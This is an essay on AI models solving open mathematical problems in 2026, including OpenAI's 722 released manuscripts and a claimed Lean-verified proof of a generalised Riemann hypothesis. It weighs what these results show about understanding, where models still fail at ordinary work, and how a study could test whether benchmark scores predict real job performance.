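Unsolved mathematical problems have no answer key that could leak, so they avoid one weakness of benchmarks. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or partial progress on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems.

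*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, had verified complete proofs for 42% of the 372. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing power used at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

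One of the October results was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to n can differ from a simple estimate, which gives each whole number x a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. Ignoring smaller factors, the October result limits the error to n^(7/8), while the hypothesis limits it to √n. For n = 10^16, these limits are 10^14 and 10^8.

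On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the hypothesis in a generalised form. The proof takes up 17.4 million lines of Lean.

Memorised answers can't explain any of this. The models did draw on what people had written, as mathematicians do. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised a technique from his own research in the proofs of two very different problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned. Lucky guesses can't explain the proofs that Lean checked either, since every line has to follow from earlier ones. These results are therefore much better evidence than any GSM8K score that the models can solve new problems.

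The 9% success rate can't be compared with a human score, because OpenAI chose problems that no one had solved. The rate also isn't a fixed limit, because the model spent only a few hours on a typical problem and the Riemann hypothesis itself was solved six weeks later.

We would learn more from knowing which problems the model failed to solve. A similar success rate on every kind of problem would suggest broad mathematical ability, whereas success mainly on problems that suit a few techniques would suggest a narrower one. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* states that by 21 September the model had solved more than 100 problems "across most areas of mathematics", which favours the broader reading. However, the mathematician Henry Wilton complained in October that OpenAI had not explained how it chose the problems. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten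 of the results.

Mathematics also suits AI better than most work does, because a program can check formal proofs, both during training and while an agent looks for its own mistakes. No program can check the freelance projects this way, which may be why models still fail at most of these projects while settling mathematical questions that experts have worked on for decades.

Even within mathematics, solving a stated problem is only part of the work. Nicholas Williams, another mathematician quoted in *Proofs and Prompts*, points out that mathematicians also have to decide what the good conjectures are. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) reports using models to suggest and prove results, but he has seen little evidence that they can build a theory over time or decide which results should organise a paper. A list of solved problems can't measure these abilities. He was describing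 models available to him before OpenAI's October release, so his experience may not apply to the internal ones.

### Who understands the proofs

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. In their view, solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

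Tao argues, in Idrissi's summary, that solving problems, building theories, training people and developing understanding used to support one another, so success at one was a reasonable sign of success at the others, and that AI is breaking that connection. The AIME competition has a similar weakness as a test of models, because it relies on links between skills that may hold only in people. Idrissi mostly agrees with Tao, but adds that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even if the proof explains little.

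De Toffoli and Duede focus on what justifies a mathematical belief. People who can follow a proof can in principle check it without taking anyone's word for it. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, which other mathematicians find because they understand the argument. Nobody can read 17.4 million lines that way. Aaronson expects it to take years to reconstruct the ideas behind the Riemann proof. He bets that the proof will stand. In November he pointed out that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed retraction, while several without one had.

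These arguments are about whether people gain understanding, so they don't settle whether the model has any. People can gain understanding from a textbook even though the book itself has none, so a clear proof doesn't establish that a model understands. An unreadable proof doesn't show that the model lacks understanding either, since a person who understood the theorem could also write one.

Researchers could test a model's understanding by changing a theorem's assumptions. For example, a continuous function on an interval that includes both endpoints always reaches a highest value. Someone who understands why can say where the proof needs the endpoints and show that the theorem fails without them. The function f(x) = x has no highest value on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, because it gets as close to 1 as you like but never reaches it.

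Researchers could do the same with a model's new theorems by removing one assumption at a time and asking the model to predict whether the theorem would still hold before it tried to prove anything. Lean could then check a proof or counterexample. A model that had found the original proof only by searching through many combinations of steps should predict badly, while one that knew why the theorem was true should predict well. The finished proof can't distinguish these two explanations, but the predictions would. They would still not satisfy someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience or an intention to communicate.

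### Weaknesses in the same months

Models that prove famous theorems still do some ordinary work badly. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI is one small employer, and its standard may be high, but a buyer would want this kind of comparison.

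NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* reports on a test of seven chatbots before the American elections of November 2026. In October, 14% of their answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or outdated. Most voters could find this information on an official website. Answering correctly depends less on reasoning than on using the current rules for the right place, which a model's training data may not contain, so a high score in mathematics gives little reason to expect accurate voting information.

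Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". The phrase describes the unevenness well, but it doesn't help predict which jobs a model will fail at. The evidence so far suggests that likely causes of failure include unnoticed errors, unwritten standards and facts that have changed since training. A test that left all of these out could predict success in mathematics and still be a poor guide to office work.

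### Data that would show how far scores forecast use

A study of predictive validity would compare many models on the same jobs. Employers would randomly assign incoming tasks to different models without telling staff which one they were using. This would avoid METR's main difficulty, because nobody would have to work without AI. Some tasks would go to older models, since differences among the leading models may be too small for any test to predict.

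Researchers should measure the finished work, including the effort people put into making it usable. For software, they could record the hours staff spent on prompting, review and repairs, and count the faults that appeared over the next six months. For freelance projects, they could record whether the client paid without asking for changes and came back with more work. The study would have to use the same harness and budget as the tests, or measure their effects separately.

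Before the work began, the researchers would publish two forecasts of each model's job performance, one based on its benchmark scores and the other only on its release date and price. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so scores could correlate strongly with job performance even if a buyer could predict it just as well from the release date.

The study would need a large sample. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.5 between a benchmark and job performance would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77, so the test could be nearly useless or very good. With 100 models, the interval would narrow to about 0.34 to 0.63. Closely related models would provide less information than the same number of independent ones, so the sample should include models from many developers.

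Finally, the researchers would repeat the forecasts for jobs they had not used to develop them. If forecasts based only on software and design jobs also predicted how well models did in accounting offices, that would be strong evidence for a general ability that matters outside tests. If the forecasts worked only for jobs like those already studied, employers would have to test models on their own work.
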